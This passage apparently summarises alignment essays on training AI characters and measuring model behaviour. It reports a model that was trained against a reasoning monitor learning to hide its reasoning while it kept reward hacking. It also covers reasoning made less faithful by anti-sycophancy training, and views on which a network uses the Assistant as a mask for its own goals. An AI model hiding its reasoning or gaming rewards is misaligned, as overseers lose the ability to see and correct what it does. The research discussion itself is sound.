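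Two of their examples involve the working that a model writes out before its answer. Training a model to ignore cues that encourage sycophancy can make this working a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. When researchers trained a model against a monitor that read its working for signs of reward hacking, the model learned to hide its reasoning and kept cheating. In both cases, a score for the targeted behaviour could improve while a problem appeared or continued elsewhere.

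The character a model shows in its working can also differ from the one in its final answer, so pressure on either could move bad behaviour into the other. Resolution's essay recommends gentle measurement, which means not training directly against the signals researchers use to see what a model is doing. It also suggests controlling broad statistics of a model's behaviour instead of forcing every response to match, because an exact match may constrain the model more than developers intended.

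A model might also have goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues discuss views on which a mechanism in the network chooses between characters for its own purposes, or the network itself is an agent that uses the Assistant as a mask. Selecting a good character could be enough if all of a model's goals belong to the characters it plays. Otherwise, a selector could specify the Assistant's values perfectly and still leave the goals that control the system unspecified.
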